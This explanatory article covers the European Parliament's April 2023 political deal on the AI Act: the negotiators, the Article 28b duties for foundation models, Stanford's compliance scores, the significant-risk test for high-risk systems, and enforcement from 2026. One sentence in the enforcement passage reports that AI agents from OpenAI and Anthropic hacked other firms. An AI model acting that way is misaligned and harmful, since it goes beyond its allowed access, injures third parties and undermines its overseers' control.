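# The European Parliament's provisional deal on the AI Act, 27 April 2023

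## How the political groups reached the deal

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. On 27 April 2023, two years after the European Commission proposed the law, the European Parliament's political groups provisionally agreed on the changes they wanted. A political group is an alliance of like-minded members of Parliament from several countries. The agreement added duties for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, lengthened the list of banned uses of AI and changed the test for classifying a system as high-risk. The text still needed votes in two committees, held on 11 May, and in the full Parliament, held on 14 June, before it became Parliament's official position. Parliament then negotiated with the member states' governments until December.

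### The proposal and the path to a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft on 21 April 2021. The *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) would regulate uses of AI according to how much harm they could do, with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Uses at the unacceptable level would be illegal. The Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* gives examples of these, including talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things and "social scoring" by governments.

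High-risk systems would stay legal, but their providers (the people or companies that develop them and put them on the market) would have to meet requirements on matters such as testing, training data and risk management. Most of these systems fall under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas and uses, such as hiring, education and policing. For limited-risk systems, the Commission proposed only some transparency towards the people who interact with them, and it proposed no requirements for the rest.

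The scheme works best for a system with one known purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A model that can write computer code, essays and legal letters has no obvious place in it until somebody puts the model to a particular use, and this difficulty dominated the last months of Parliament's talks.

The Commission proposes laws, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve an identical text, as the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020) sets out. Each first settles its own position. In Parliament, the responsible committees vote first, followed by the full chamber, known as the plenary. This process gives Parliament's negotiators a mandate for the trilogues, the talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission on the final wording.

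The Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December 2022, before Parliament had agreed its own, so the trilogues could not start until Parliament was ready. The Council's position, announced in *Council of EU* (2022), limited the definition of AI to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based methods. It extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and removed from the high-risk class systems that were unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. It mostly deferred the rules for general-purpose AI, meaning AI without one specific purpose, to a later implementing act that would settle how the high-risk requirements should apply.

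### The negotiators

A committee hands each proposal to one political group, which nominates a rapporteur to draft Parliament's position. The other groups may appoint shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate the file on their group's behalf and can later join the team that faces the Council. The AI Act had two lead committees, on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and on civil liberties (LIBE), and therefore two co-rapporteurs: Brando Benifei of Italy for IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania for LIBE. Parliament's research service gives the full cast in a briefing by Madiega (2021), *Artificial intelligence act*, updated in 2024:

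| Group | Orientation | Co-rapporteur | Shadow rapporteurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPP | Centre-right | – | Deirdre Clune, Axel Voss |
| S&D | Centre-left | Brando Benifei | Petar Vitanov |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | Dragoș Tudorache | Svenja Hahn |
| Greens/EFA | Green and regionalist | – | Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak |
| ECR | Conservative | – | Rob Rooken, Kosma Złotowski |
| ID | Nationalist right | – | Jean-Lin Lacapelle, Jaak Madison |
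| The Left | Left | – | Cornelia Ernst, Kateřina Konečná |

The negotiations involved more people than this list shows, because other committees also had a say. "You have to talk to some 20 MEPs every time," Benifei complained in Reuters' *As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules* (2023). MEPs had tabled more than 3,000 amendments. The co-rapporteurs had to replace these with compromise amendments, single texts that several groups could accept in place of their competing versions.

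### From the February drafts to the agreement

Benifei and Tudorache hoped to finish in February 2023. On 6 February they circulated a new version of Annex III which, PYMNTS (2023) reported, treated AI-generated text as high-risk if readers could mistake it for human writing. They then called the shadow rapporteurs to a five-hour meeting in Strasbourg. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted decisions there and a committee vote in March, but the meeting ended without agreement. Reuters dated the meeting to 13 February, but it more likely took place on Wednesday 15 February, the day Table.Media had announced and the date on one of the compromise drafts.

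Much of the later agreement was already in the drafts of 16 January, 15 February and 3 March, which Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* describes. These included a duty to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, a ban on some predictive policing, a ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and the idea that an Annex III system should count as high-risk only if it poses a significant risk. At the end of February, after feedback from the Strasbourg meeting, the co-rapporteurs circulated further texts. According to IAPP's *Co-rapporteurs circulate latest AI Act compromises* (2023), these covered the bans, the high-risk duties, regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments), and a dedicated AI office.

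The missing piece was a regime for the models themselves. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, days before the Council adopted its position, and by 7 March Volpicelli (2023), in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, had European rule-makers going "back to the drawing board". Tudorache's own statements show how fast opinion moved. In February he told Reuters that the Act was not going to cover generative AI in any depth. In March, in Briefly's *AI vs EU*, he promised rules "to govern general-purpose AI, and foundational models in particular", and he and Benifei had by then shown colleagues a first plan. (Parliament's eventual term was "foundation model": a model trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many distinct tasks.)

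Meanwhile the groups worked through the rest of the text. By 22 March they had discussed 14 sets of compromise amendments, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs hold more meetings to reach common position on artificial intelligence legislation* (2023), and had settled the definition of AI. On 29 March they decided that every user of a high-risk system would have to carry out an impact assessment. Mangin's *'AI Act', MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* gave the timetable at the time as a committee vote on 26 April and a plenary vote on 31 May. At another political meeting on 13 April, the negotiators agreed on several more chapters, but not on the list of banned uses. A leaked draft dated 14 April shows the text at that point.

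On 17 April, twelve of the MEPs working on the AI Act published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). It responded to a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, that had called for a six-month halt to the development of powerful AI. The MEPs shared some of the institute's concerns but rejected its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse the halt. They undertook to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the Act. They also asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit to agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They wanted the EU and US officials who led the Trade and Technology Council, a transatlantic forum, to prepare the summit's agenda. They called on democratic countries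 to consider systems of oversight and on other countries to show restraint. They asked AI companies for safer models, more openness towards regulators and an assurance that the companies would keep control of what they were building.

The letter's signatories matter more to the negotiations than the summit. Both co-rapporteurs signed, as did all eight shadow rapporteurs from the EPP, S&D, Renew, the Greens and the ECR. Nobody from ID or The Left did. Negotiators from five of the seven groups had now publicly promised to act "within the framework of the AI Act". This settled the question of whether to regulate general-purpose AI through a separate law, which some MEPs had favoured.

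On the same day, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that providers of generative AI should disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, according to Coulter and Mukherjee's interview-based Reuters article, *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. The article describes a small group working out the rules for such systems over eleven days. That account fits the copyright clause better than the rest of the rules, which the co-rapporteurs had begun to present in March.

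Agence Europe reported that MEPs had postponed the committee vote planned for 26 April because of ChatGPT and similar systems, and had given themselves until 11 May to agree. The vote had already been delayed from March. The political groups met on Wednesday 26 April, negotiated until the last moment and reached a deal on Thursday 27 April.

### What the groups promised each other

According to an unnamed Parliament official cited in Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the pact meant that all groups would have to support the compromise "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments". A group therefore could not vote against the parts it disliked or propose its own wording for them.

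The EPP obtained a partial exception. It could still try to change one provision, the restriction on identifying people from recorded images after the event. But it agreed not to make this a "key" vote, meaning a vote on which its support for the whole Act would depend. If the chamber rejected its amendment, the EPP was still supposed to vote for the law.

The EPP had opposed a ban on AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications. The other groups dropped the ban, and in exchange the EPP accepted wider limits on biometric identification. The Greens got environmental harm included in the rules on critical infrastructure, and the centre-left got the recommender systems of the largest online platforms added to the high-risk list. Hahn, for the liberals, welcomed that the text did not classify all models like ChatGPT as high-risk. Voss failed to secure a requirement that companies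 ask rights holders for permission before training on their works.

If each group had kept its right to table amendments, each would have had a reason to reopen the point on which it had lost while holding on to what it had won. Some of these attempts would probably have succeeded, because different changes can attract different majorities. A group that lost its main gain this way would have had little reason to keep supporting the concessions it had made in return. The ban on amendments removes this temptation for every group at once, and each can accept the ban as long as it prefers the whole package to a contest over amendments.

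The EPP's exception was serious because it covered the provision the EPP had accepted in exchange for the other groups dropping the monitoring ban. Those groups therefore risked giving up the ban without getting the provision in return. Their protection was that the EPP would have to win a majority for its amendment on the merits, without threatening to bring down the Act.

People close to the talks did not take the political promise for granted. Two weeks before the committee vote, one of them told Coulter and Mukherjee, "We are waiting to see if the deal holds until then." On 10 May, the day before the vote, Table.Media confirmed that the shadow rapporteurs had agreed to support all the compromises, but called the arrangement "rickety".

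### The definition, the principles and the AI Office

Three parts of the package apply across the whole Act. The first is the definition of an AI system, which determines what the Act covers. The Commission had proposed a general description combined with a list of programming techniques that the Commission could update later. Parliament dropped the list and adopted a definition close to the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

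Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* compares the OECD's and Parliament's definitions of AI. Both describe a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual surroundings, but they differ on where the system's goals come from. The OECD referred to "human-defined objectives", while Parliament's draft of 3 March has "explicit or implicit objectives" and adds that the system operates with varying levels of autonomy. Parliament's wording would therefore cover a system even if nobody wrote down its goals. In the text of 14 June 2023, published in the Official Journal by the European Parliament (2024), MEPs gave legal certainty and wide acceptance as their reasons for staying close to international work. They also specified that "predictions" include content, which puts text and image generators clearly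 within the definition.

The general principles, Article 4a in the June text, cover all AI systems, however harmless. There are six of them:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being

The co-rapporteurs' office circulated a proposal for Article 4a just before the meeting of 26 April, although Inside Privacy had already found a similar article in the earlier drafts. According to Euractiv, the article was not meant to create new obligations. Its principles were to take effect indirectly, through the technical standards and guidance documents that companies would follow to comply. A provider could not breach Article 4a itself, but a standard might include the same principle.

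Parliament proposed the AI Office to coordinate 27 national enforcement systems. The Commission had planned a board, and the Council wanted to give that board more autonomy. Benifei wanted to go further than the Commission, but in IAPP's *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations* he doubted that Parliament would back a "full-fledged agency". At the end of March the groups accepted the idea of a new body but still disagreed about its powers. Digital Watch's *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote* (2023) summarises the text as of early May, in which the office was an EU body that would support uniform application of the Act and cross-border investigations. The Commission created today's AI Office by its own decision in January 2024.

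### What the documents show

No official text of the deal is available. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the EU's register of the procedure's steps, lists nothing from Parliament before the plenary decision of 14 June 2023. Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office, compiled the collection at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Documents*. For the lead committees, it has nothing between the draft report and amendments of 2022 and the text of June 2023. The first official version after the deal is the draft mandate that the committees adopted on 11 May.

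That version differs slightly from what the groups agreed on 27 April. Euractiv expected minor technical adjustments, and Digital Watch noted that the text prepared for the committees included "last-minute changes". If a provision appears in the committee text but in no report from late April, it is unclear whether it was part of the original deal. For example, Euractiv's report of the deal does not mention the AI Office, although the groups had been discussing such a body for months.

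The press coverage also has fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. IAPP, PYMNTS and Biometric Update all relied on Euractiv for the drafts they described, and a May 2023 note from the law firm DLA Piper, *AI Act the European way forward*, cites Euractiv in its first three footnotes. The main independent accounts are the Reuters interviews and Mangin's short report, *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. Mangin confirms the date and outline of the deal but contradicts Euractiv on one detail. Both list four areas in which the groups would ban emotion recognition, but Mangin lists health where Euractiv lists education.

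The pact between the groups is even harder to document, because the only sources for its terms are one anonymous official, Euractiv's account of the EPP's exception and Table.Media's brief confirmation. It is unknown whether anyone wrote the pact down, or whether ID and The Left, which were absent from the April letter, considered themselves bound by it.

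## Obligations for foundation models and generative AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal tied its requirements to a system's intended purpose, so a firm that built a product on a large language model would have carried nearly all the duties. That firm usually cannot see the training data and had no part in the training. The proposal covered the model's maker in little more than a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law. Under that recital, suppliers of "pre-trained models", among others, should cooperate with providers "as appropriate".

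The European Parliament gave makers of foundation models their own duties, which apply however the model is later used. In its text of 14 June 2023, Parliament explained that firms building on somebody else's model do not control its development and are in a weak position to bargain with its maker. Under the same text, the new duties do not turn foundation models into high-risk systems.

### The definition

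Parliament's text defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a large and varied body of data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many different tasks. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau et al., 2024) notes that this is close to the definition Stanford researchers gave when they introduced the term in 2021. Parliament's definition sets no minimum for data, computing power or number of users. MEPs excluded simpler pre-trained models that suit only a limited set of applications, because their behaviour is easier to interpret and therefore less unpredictable.

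Parliament separately defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can be adapted to many applications it was not specifically designed for. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that runs on foundation models such as GPT-4. The new duties, in Article 28b (Amendment 399), fall mainly on the provider of the foundation model.

### The duties in Article 28b

The provider has to meet seven requirements before it puts a foundation model on the market. It makes no difference whether the provider offers the model alone, inside a product, as an online service or under an open-source licence. The provider must:

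- (a) identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain
- (b) use only datasets under appropriate data governance, including checks for suitability and bias
- (c) design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and assess these by suitable methods
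- (d) apply standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste, and make the model's consumption measurable
- (e) write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream providers
- (f) set up a quality management system
- (g) register the model in an EU database

"Corrigibility" comes from AI safety research, where it describes how readily people can correct a system or shut it down. Parliament did not define the term or specify what level would be appropriate. The article gives involving independent experts as an example of a suitable method for both (a) and (c).

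The provider would have to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the model's release. The public database entry would cover the model's data sources, its capabilities and limits, the computing power and time used in training, and test results. For any remaining risk, the entry would have to state why the provider could not mitigate it.

Three further duties apply to generative AI, which the text defines as systems specifically intended to generate content such as complex text, images, audio or video. The duties bind providers of foundation models used in these systems and firms that specialise a foundation model into such a system. These providers must comply with the Act's rule on telling people that they are dealing with AI. They must train the model with adequate safeguards against output that breaches EU law, without prejudice to fundamental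 rights such as freedom of expression. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Rights holders would learn something from the summary about the use of their works, but this article would not require providers to get their permission.

A company that breached Article 28b could be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage would apply to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*, published before the committee vote, gives the same figures. Tudorache told the agency that the negotiators had sought consistency with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's recent laws on online platforms. The Commission had originally proposed a ceiling twice as high for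 most breaches of the AI Act, at €20 million or 4%.

### What changed after the draft of 14 April

Most of Article 28b was already in the leaked draft of 14 April, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*. The duties on data governance, documentation, quality management and registration are almost identical. The other clauses differ as follows:

| Matter | Draft of 14 April | Text of 14 June |
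| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model is | A "foundational model", defined as an AI system | A "foundation model", defined as an "AI system model" |
| Independent experts | Must take part in reducing risks and evaluating the model | One example of an appropriate method |
| Energy and waste | No clause | Clause (d) |
| Business customers | Identity checks and monitoring of use | No clause |
| Serious incidents | Provider notifies the national authority | No duty in Article 28b |
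| Models offered through an API | Provider cooperates for as long as the service runs, with exceptions | In a recital only |
| Unlawful output | Safeguards against illegal content | Safeguards against breaches of EU law, with a reference to freedom of expression |
| Copyrighted training data | Document and disclose its use | Document its use and publish a summary |

The customer checks were the most intrusive part of the April draft. Before a downstream provider could use a model, the model's provider would have had to collect the downstream provider's contact details, a copy of an identity document, any trade register entry, and a signed commitment to use the model lawfully. The list closely resembles what the Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect from traders. After release, the model's provider would have had to continue these "know your business customer" checks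 through random samples, recording the model's intended and actual uses. It would also have had to monitor public incidents and notify the authorities of serious ones.

Article 28 partly makes up for the loss of the API clause, because it still obliges the provider to help a firm that integrates the model directly into a high-risk system. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers.) The rule on how long that help must last moved to a recital, which can guide a court's reading of the law but cannot create a duty by itself.

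Only the change on unlawful output has a date close to the deal. Euractiv described it as the one significant last-minute change to the model rules. It would require generative models to comply with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The energy clause must also have been added between 14 and 27 April, since the same report mentions environmental standards for foundation models. The requirement to publish a summary of copyrighted data appears in the committee text of 11 May, which Inside Privacy (2023) describes. The duty to disclose the data was already in the draft of 14 April, three days before the date that Coulter and Mukherjee gave for the co-rapporteurs' proposal.

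The available sources don't show when or why the negotiators removed the customer checks, the incident notification or the API clause. They also don't show when the wording on independent experts was weakened, but a recital in the June text suggests why. In it, MEPs acknowledged that methods for third-party auditing of foundation models were still being developed and that expertise was lacking. A strict duty to involve outside experts might have been hard to meet.

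Parliament kept the draft's definition of "large training runs" as the production of a powerful AI model with computing resources "above a very high threshold". It left the threshold to the AI Office, which would publish guidelines on it, record known cases and report every year on the development and use of foundation models. No duty for companies depended on the term, so a provider whose training run exceeded the threshold would have had the same obligations under Article 28b as every other provider.

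### An invented example: an open model in a hiring tool

Suppose a firm called Alder trains a text model and publishes it under an open-source licence. A second firm, Birch, uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to employers. The rules in this example are those of June 2023.

Alder is the provider of a foundation model. Parliament exempted many open-source AI components from the Act but expressly excluded foundation models, so Alder owes all seven duties in Article 28b. It probably also owes the three generative duties, because other people are likely to use its text model in systems that generate text. This wording is awkward because Alder cannot control what they build.

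Birch is the provider of the hiring tool. Hiring is on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk if it also poses a significant risk of harm. If it does, Birch must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data and human oversight. Under Article 28, Birch would have the same obligations if it modified an existing general-purpose system so substantially that the system became high-risk. If Birch specialised the model to write reports on candidates, Birch itself would take on the duties for generative AI.

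Because Birch has integrated the model directly into a high-risk system, Article 28 requires Alder to supply the documentation, technical access or other help that Birch needs to comply, though Alder may protect its trade secrets. Under the article, the two firms should also specify this help in a written agreement. Such an agreement is realistic when one company buys access from another, but Alder may not know that Birch exists. Thorough documentation published with the model would probably have to replace individual help.

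If the firms signed a contract and Birch were a small company, Article 28a would protect Birch against unfair terms that Alder imposed, such as an exclusion of liability for gross negligence. Neither firm could use the contract to pass its fines on to the other.

The April draft would have been much harder for Alder to comply with. Alder would have had to collect identity documents from all users before letting them use the model, which is incompatible with a public download. A company selling API access already has customer accounts and could have added the checks to its registration process.

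### Stanford's assessment of June 2023

The day after the plenary vote, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They found 22 requirements for model providers in Parliament's text and selected the 12 that they could use to assess existing companies from public information. Three of these requirements were about data, two about computing resources, four about the model itself and three about its deployment.

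They assessed ten providers, each through its flagship model, and gave 0 to 4 points for each requirement, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored everything independently before the whole team settled the final marks. The lead authors' scores agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

No provider came close to full marks. BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest, with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) lists 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each received less than a quarter of the available points.

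The ten providers generally scored poorly on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. The registration rules would have required them to explain why they had been unable to mitigate particular risks, but none did. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023) that he was most worried by how often companies failed to disclose whether their safeguards worked.

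Open and closed models had different weaknesses. The open-source group EleutherAI scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing resources, while PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12 on deployment. Developers of open models tend to publish how they made them but have little control over their later use. Developers of closed models can monitor use, but they often treat their training data as a commercial secret or a legal risk.

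The researchers argued that compliance was feasible. For each requirement, they took the better of the scores for OpenAI and BigScience, which gave a total of 42. This shows that one or the other already did most of what was required, but it is weaker evidence that a single company could meet all the requirements, because open release helps with some and hinders others. The assessment also left out several of the most demanding requirements, so the scores understated the difficulty of complying with all 22, as the researchers acknowledged.

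The results cover what companies disclosed in June 2023, measured on a scale the researchers had to devise. They do not show which models were safest, and both the companies' practices and the law have changed considerably since then.

### Objections and replies

Companies objected to rules that applied to every foundation model regardless of its size or use. At the end of June 2023, more than 150 executives of European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and Renault, complained in an open letter of heavy regulation and disproportionate compliance costs. Article 28b did impose the same obligations on a start-up as on Google. Parliament could reply that a downstream firm needs sound data and good documentation whatever the size of its supplier, and that small, narrow models fell outside the definition of a foundation model.

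That reply is convincing for documentation but less so for risks to democracy or public safety, which depend much more on how capable and widely used a model is. Bommasani and colleagues, who supported the rules, recommended adding a duty to report how people use the models, but suggested limiting it to the most influential providers. They cited the Digital Services Act, which has special rules for very large platforms.

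Many open-source developers also earn nothing from their models, and some are loose groups of volunteers who would struggle to run a quality management system or keep records for ten years. But defects in a free model are no less harmful to people who depend on products built with it. The Stanford scores suggest that open developers would have found it easier than their commercial rivals to disclose their data and computing resources. Without the customer checks, most of the remaining work came before release, when an open developer still controls the model. Article 28b would have burdened open developers, but they could still have released their models openly, which the April draft might have made impossible.

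The vagueness of the text is harder to defend. A company could face a fine of 2% of its turnover for a model without "appropriate" interpretability, although researchers had no agreed way to measure it. EU product laws often set general requirements and leave the details to technical standards, and Parliament planned to do the same here, with help from the AI Office on benchmarks. But only the duty to reduce energy use and waste would have been delayed until the standards were ready. If the standards had been late, companies would have had to comply with the other clauses without knowing exactly what they required.

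### From Article 28b to the final law

Under Article 4b of its position, the Council would have applied adapted high-risk requirements only to general-purpose AI systems that might be used for a high-risk purpose. The duties in Parliament's deal covered foundation models themselves, even if nobody used them for a high-risk purpose.

In the trilogues, negotiators moved towards separate rules for the most powerful models. On 7 November 2023 Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, proposed that the Commission alone enforce certain model obligations, with the power to demand access to a model. "High-impact" models would also undergo adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model fail, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Later that month France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models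 and wanted companies to commit to codes of conduct instead, initially without sanctions. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies developing such models.

The December 2023 agreement kept binding rules for these models, which the final law calls "general-purpose AI models", but divided the rules into two tiers. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their models' training content, and most must also give documentation to downstream firms and the authorities. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. By default, a model belongs to this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Bommasani and colleagues counted eight models from seven developers above that level in August 2024.

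The final rules are lighter than Article 28b for most providers. Parliament wanted all providers to mitigate risks, but the final rules require this only of a small group. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from much of the documentation. The public also receives less information, because the training summary is the only public disclosure specific to these models. Unlike Parliament's version, the summary is not limited to copyrighted material. The April draft had dropped incident reporting, but the final rules require it for models with systemic risk. The maximum fine rose to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

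These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the office can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

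Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and followed a series of security incidents at major AI companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. It began after the companies' AI agents hacked other firms, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

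The 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems, and the European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as their starting date. If Alder released its model today, it would already need a copyright policy and a public training summary, while Birch would have another year before the high-risk requirements applied to its hiring tool.

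## When a system counts as high-risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal had two routes into the high-risk class. The first covered AI in products that already need an outside safety check under other EU laws, such as medical devices, and Parliament left it almost unchanged. The second was Annex III, which automatically made any system intended for a listed use high-risk. Classification was fairly easy because a provider only had to compare its product with the list. But the list described uses in broad terms, such as recruitment, so it covered trivial programs as well as dangerous ones. The political groups kept the list and added a condition.

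### The significant-risk test

Under Article 6(2) of the European Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 (Amendment 234), a system is high-risk if it falls within an area or use listed in Annex III and poses a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For critical infrastructure, such as energy grids, a significant risk of harm to the environment is enough. The April deal already included this test. Euractiv described it when reporting the agreement and quoted a definition of "significant risk" almost identical to the one Parliament later adopted.

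Parliament defined a risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Whether the risk is significant depends on:

- its severity
- its intensity, which the text does not distinguish from severity, but which could mean how strongly the people concerned feel the effects
- its probability
- how long its effects last
- whether it can affect an individual, many people or a particular group

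This definition is partly circular, since it defines a significant risk as one that is "significant as a result of" these factors together. It sets no thresholds or weights for the factors, so two careful providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. The last factor rules out very little, because harm to one individual can qualify, but this also means a provider can't dismiss a grave harm because few people would suffer it.

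Article 7 contained a much fuller set of criteria, including how autonomously a system acts, whether people can opt out of its output and how easily the result can be reversed. The Commission was to use these criteria when adding uses to Annex III or removing them. Providers assessing their own products did not have to apply them.

Parliament expected the Commission to make the test workable by issuing guidelines six months before the Act entered into force. This deadline was odd because EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, so the guidelines would have been due months before the law was published. MEPs probably meant the later date when the rules would start to apply.

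### Claiming an exemption

A provider who thinks its listed system poses no significant risk would have to send a reasoned notification to the national supervisory authority (Amendment 235), or to the AI Office if the system is intended for two or more member states. The authority would have three months to object and would only have to reply if it considered the classification wrong, so silence would in effect be acceptance.

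The provider could start selling during the three months, but would face a fine if it had misclassified the system (Amendment 236). The authorities would report to the AI Office every year on how many notifications they had received, in which areas, and what they had decided (Amendment 237). Euractiv's report of the deal does not mention this procedure, so it can be dated with confidence only to the June text.

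### An invented example: two ways of sorting CVs

Suppose Birch, the fictional maker of hiring software, sells two versions of its tool. One ranks applicants, and recruiters read only the top-ranked CVs. The other sorts CVs by the vacancy each applicant named, and recruiters read all of them.

Under the Commission's rule, both versions are high-risk, because both are for recruitment. Under Parliament's rule, Birch would have to consider each factor:

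| Factor | Ranking version | Filing version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | A qualified applicant loses the chance of a job | A CV ends up in the wrong folder |
| Intensity | Nobody may ever read the CV | A recruiter still reads the CV |
| Probability | Unknown without testing, and higher if the training data reflect past discrimination | Misfiling may be common, but it rarely does harm |
| Duration | Possibly months, if many employers use the tool | Until a recruiter notices |
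| People affected | Possibly a whole group, such as older applicants | Individual applicants |

The ranking version would almost certainly remain high-risk. Birch has a good case for exempting the filing version. If it notifies the authority on 1 March, the authority has until 1 June to object. If Birch starts selling in April and the authority objects in May, Birch risks a fine. If it waits until June and hears nothing, it can sell the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, although the authority keeps its general power to act against dangerous systems.

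### What Parliament added to the list

The centre-left's addition, the recommender systems of very large platforms, is narrower in the June text than in the press reports. It covers only social media platforms' recommendations of content posted by users, so a large online shop that suggests products would not be affected. The Greens' addition, environmental harm from critical infrastructure, concerned the test more than the list. Euractiv wrote of a "severe" environmental risk, but the June text uses "significant", as it does for harm to people.

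Parliament also added systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or the way people vote. According to Agence Europe's *Tudorache Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as high risk*, the co-rapporteurs' draft report had already covered AI that parties or politicians use to influence voters, so the addition was not a concession to one group in the last round of bargaining. The June text leaves out software that voters never encounter directly, such as tools for planning a campaign's logistics.

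Several less publicised additions affect more ordinary situations, including software that watches for cheating in exams, systems that help decide who can get health or life insurance, systems that prioritise emergency patients, and tools that forecast migration. Parliament also removed police software for detecting deepfakes and credit-scoring systems used to detect financial fraud from the list. It took police tools for predicting who will offend out of Annex III too, but only because it wanted to ban them.

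### The duties that came with the label

Most of the high-risk requirements fall on the provider, but Parliament also gave a substantial duty to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own work. Under Article 29a (Amendment 413), an employer that bought Birch's ranking tool would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The employer would describe the tool's purpose, where and for how long it would be in use, and whom it was likely to affect. It would also have to identify foreseeable harms, particularly to marginalised or vulnerable people, and make a detailed plan for reducing those harms. Without such a plan, the employer could not use the tool and would have to inform Birch and the authority.

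Deployers, except small and medium-sized firms, would also have to notify the authority and involve representatives of the people affected, such as equality bodies and trade unions, who would have six weeks to respond. Parliament exempted critical infrastructure from the whole assessment. The June text places the duty on deployers, although Agence Europe had reported before the committee vote that it would fall on "suppliers". Deployers are the more sensible choice, since Birch cannot know how each employer will use its rankings.

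Parliament also tightened the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias. To find out whether its tool disadvantages members of a religion, Birch needs to know which applicants belong to it, but data protection law generally restricts processing that information. The Commission had proposed an exception for providers of high-risk systems, with safeguards. Under Parliament's stricter version (Amendment 290), Birch could use the data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It would have to pseudonymise the data (replace names and other direct identifiers), share them with nobody, delete them afterwards and document why it had needed them.

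Euractiv reported that the deal would let providers use sensitive data only if pseudonymised or encrypted data had also proved inadequate. This is stricter than the June text, which treats pseudonymisation as a safeguard for the sensitive data themselves. Either the negotiators changed the clause after 27 April or Euractiv misread it.

Providers would have to build high-risk systems that could log their energy consumption and allow their resource use and environmental impact to be measured or calculated throughout their life (Amendment 297). The text set no limit on any of these.

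### The dispute over self-classification

The argument for the additional condition is that the Commission's list imposed the same requirements on both of Birch's tools, although only one could do much harm. Paperwork for the filing version would cost money and protect almost nobody. Industry associations argued more broadly in DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) that they supported regulation according to risk but objected to measures they considered disproportionate.

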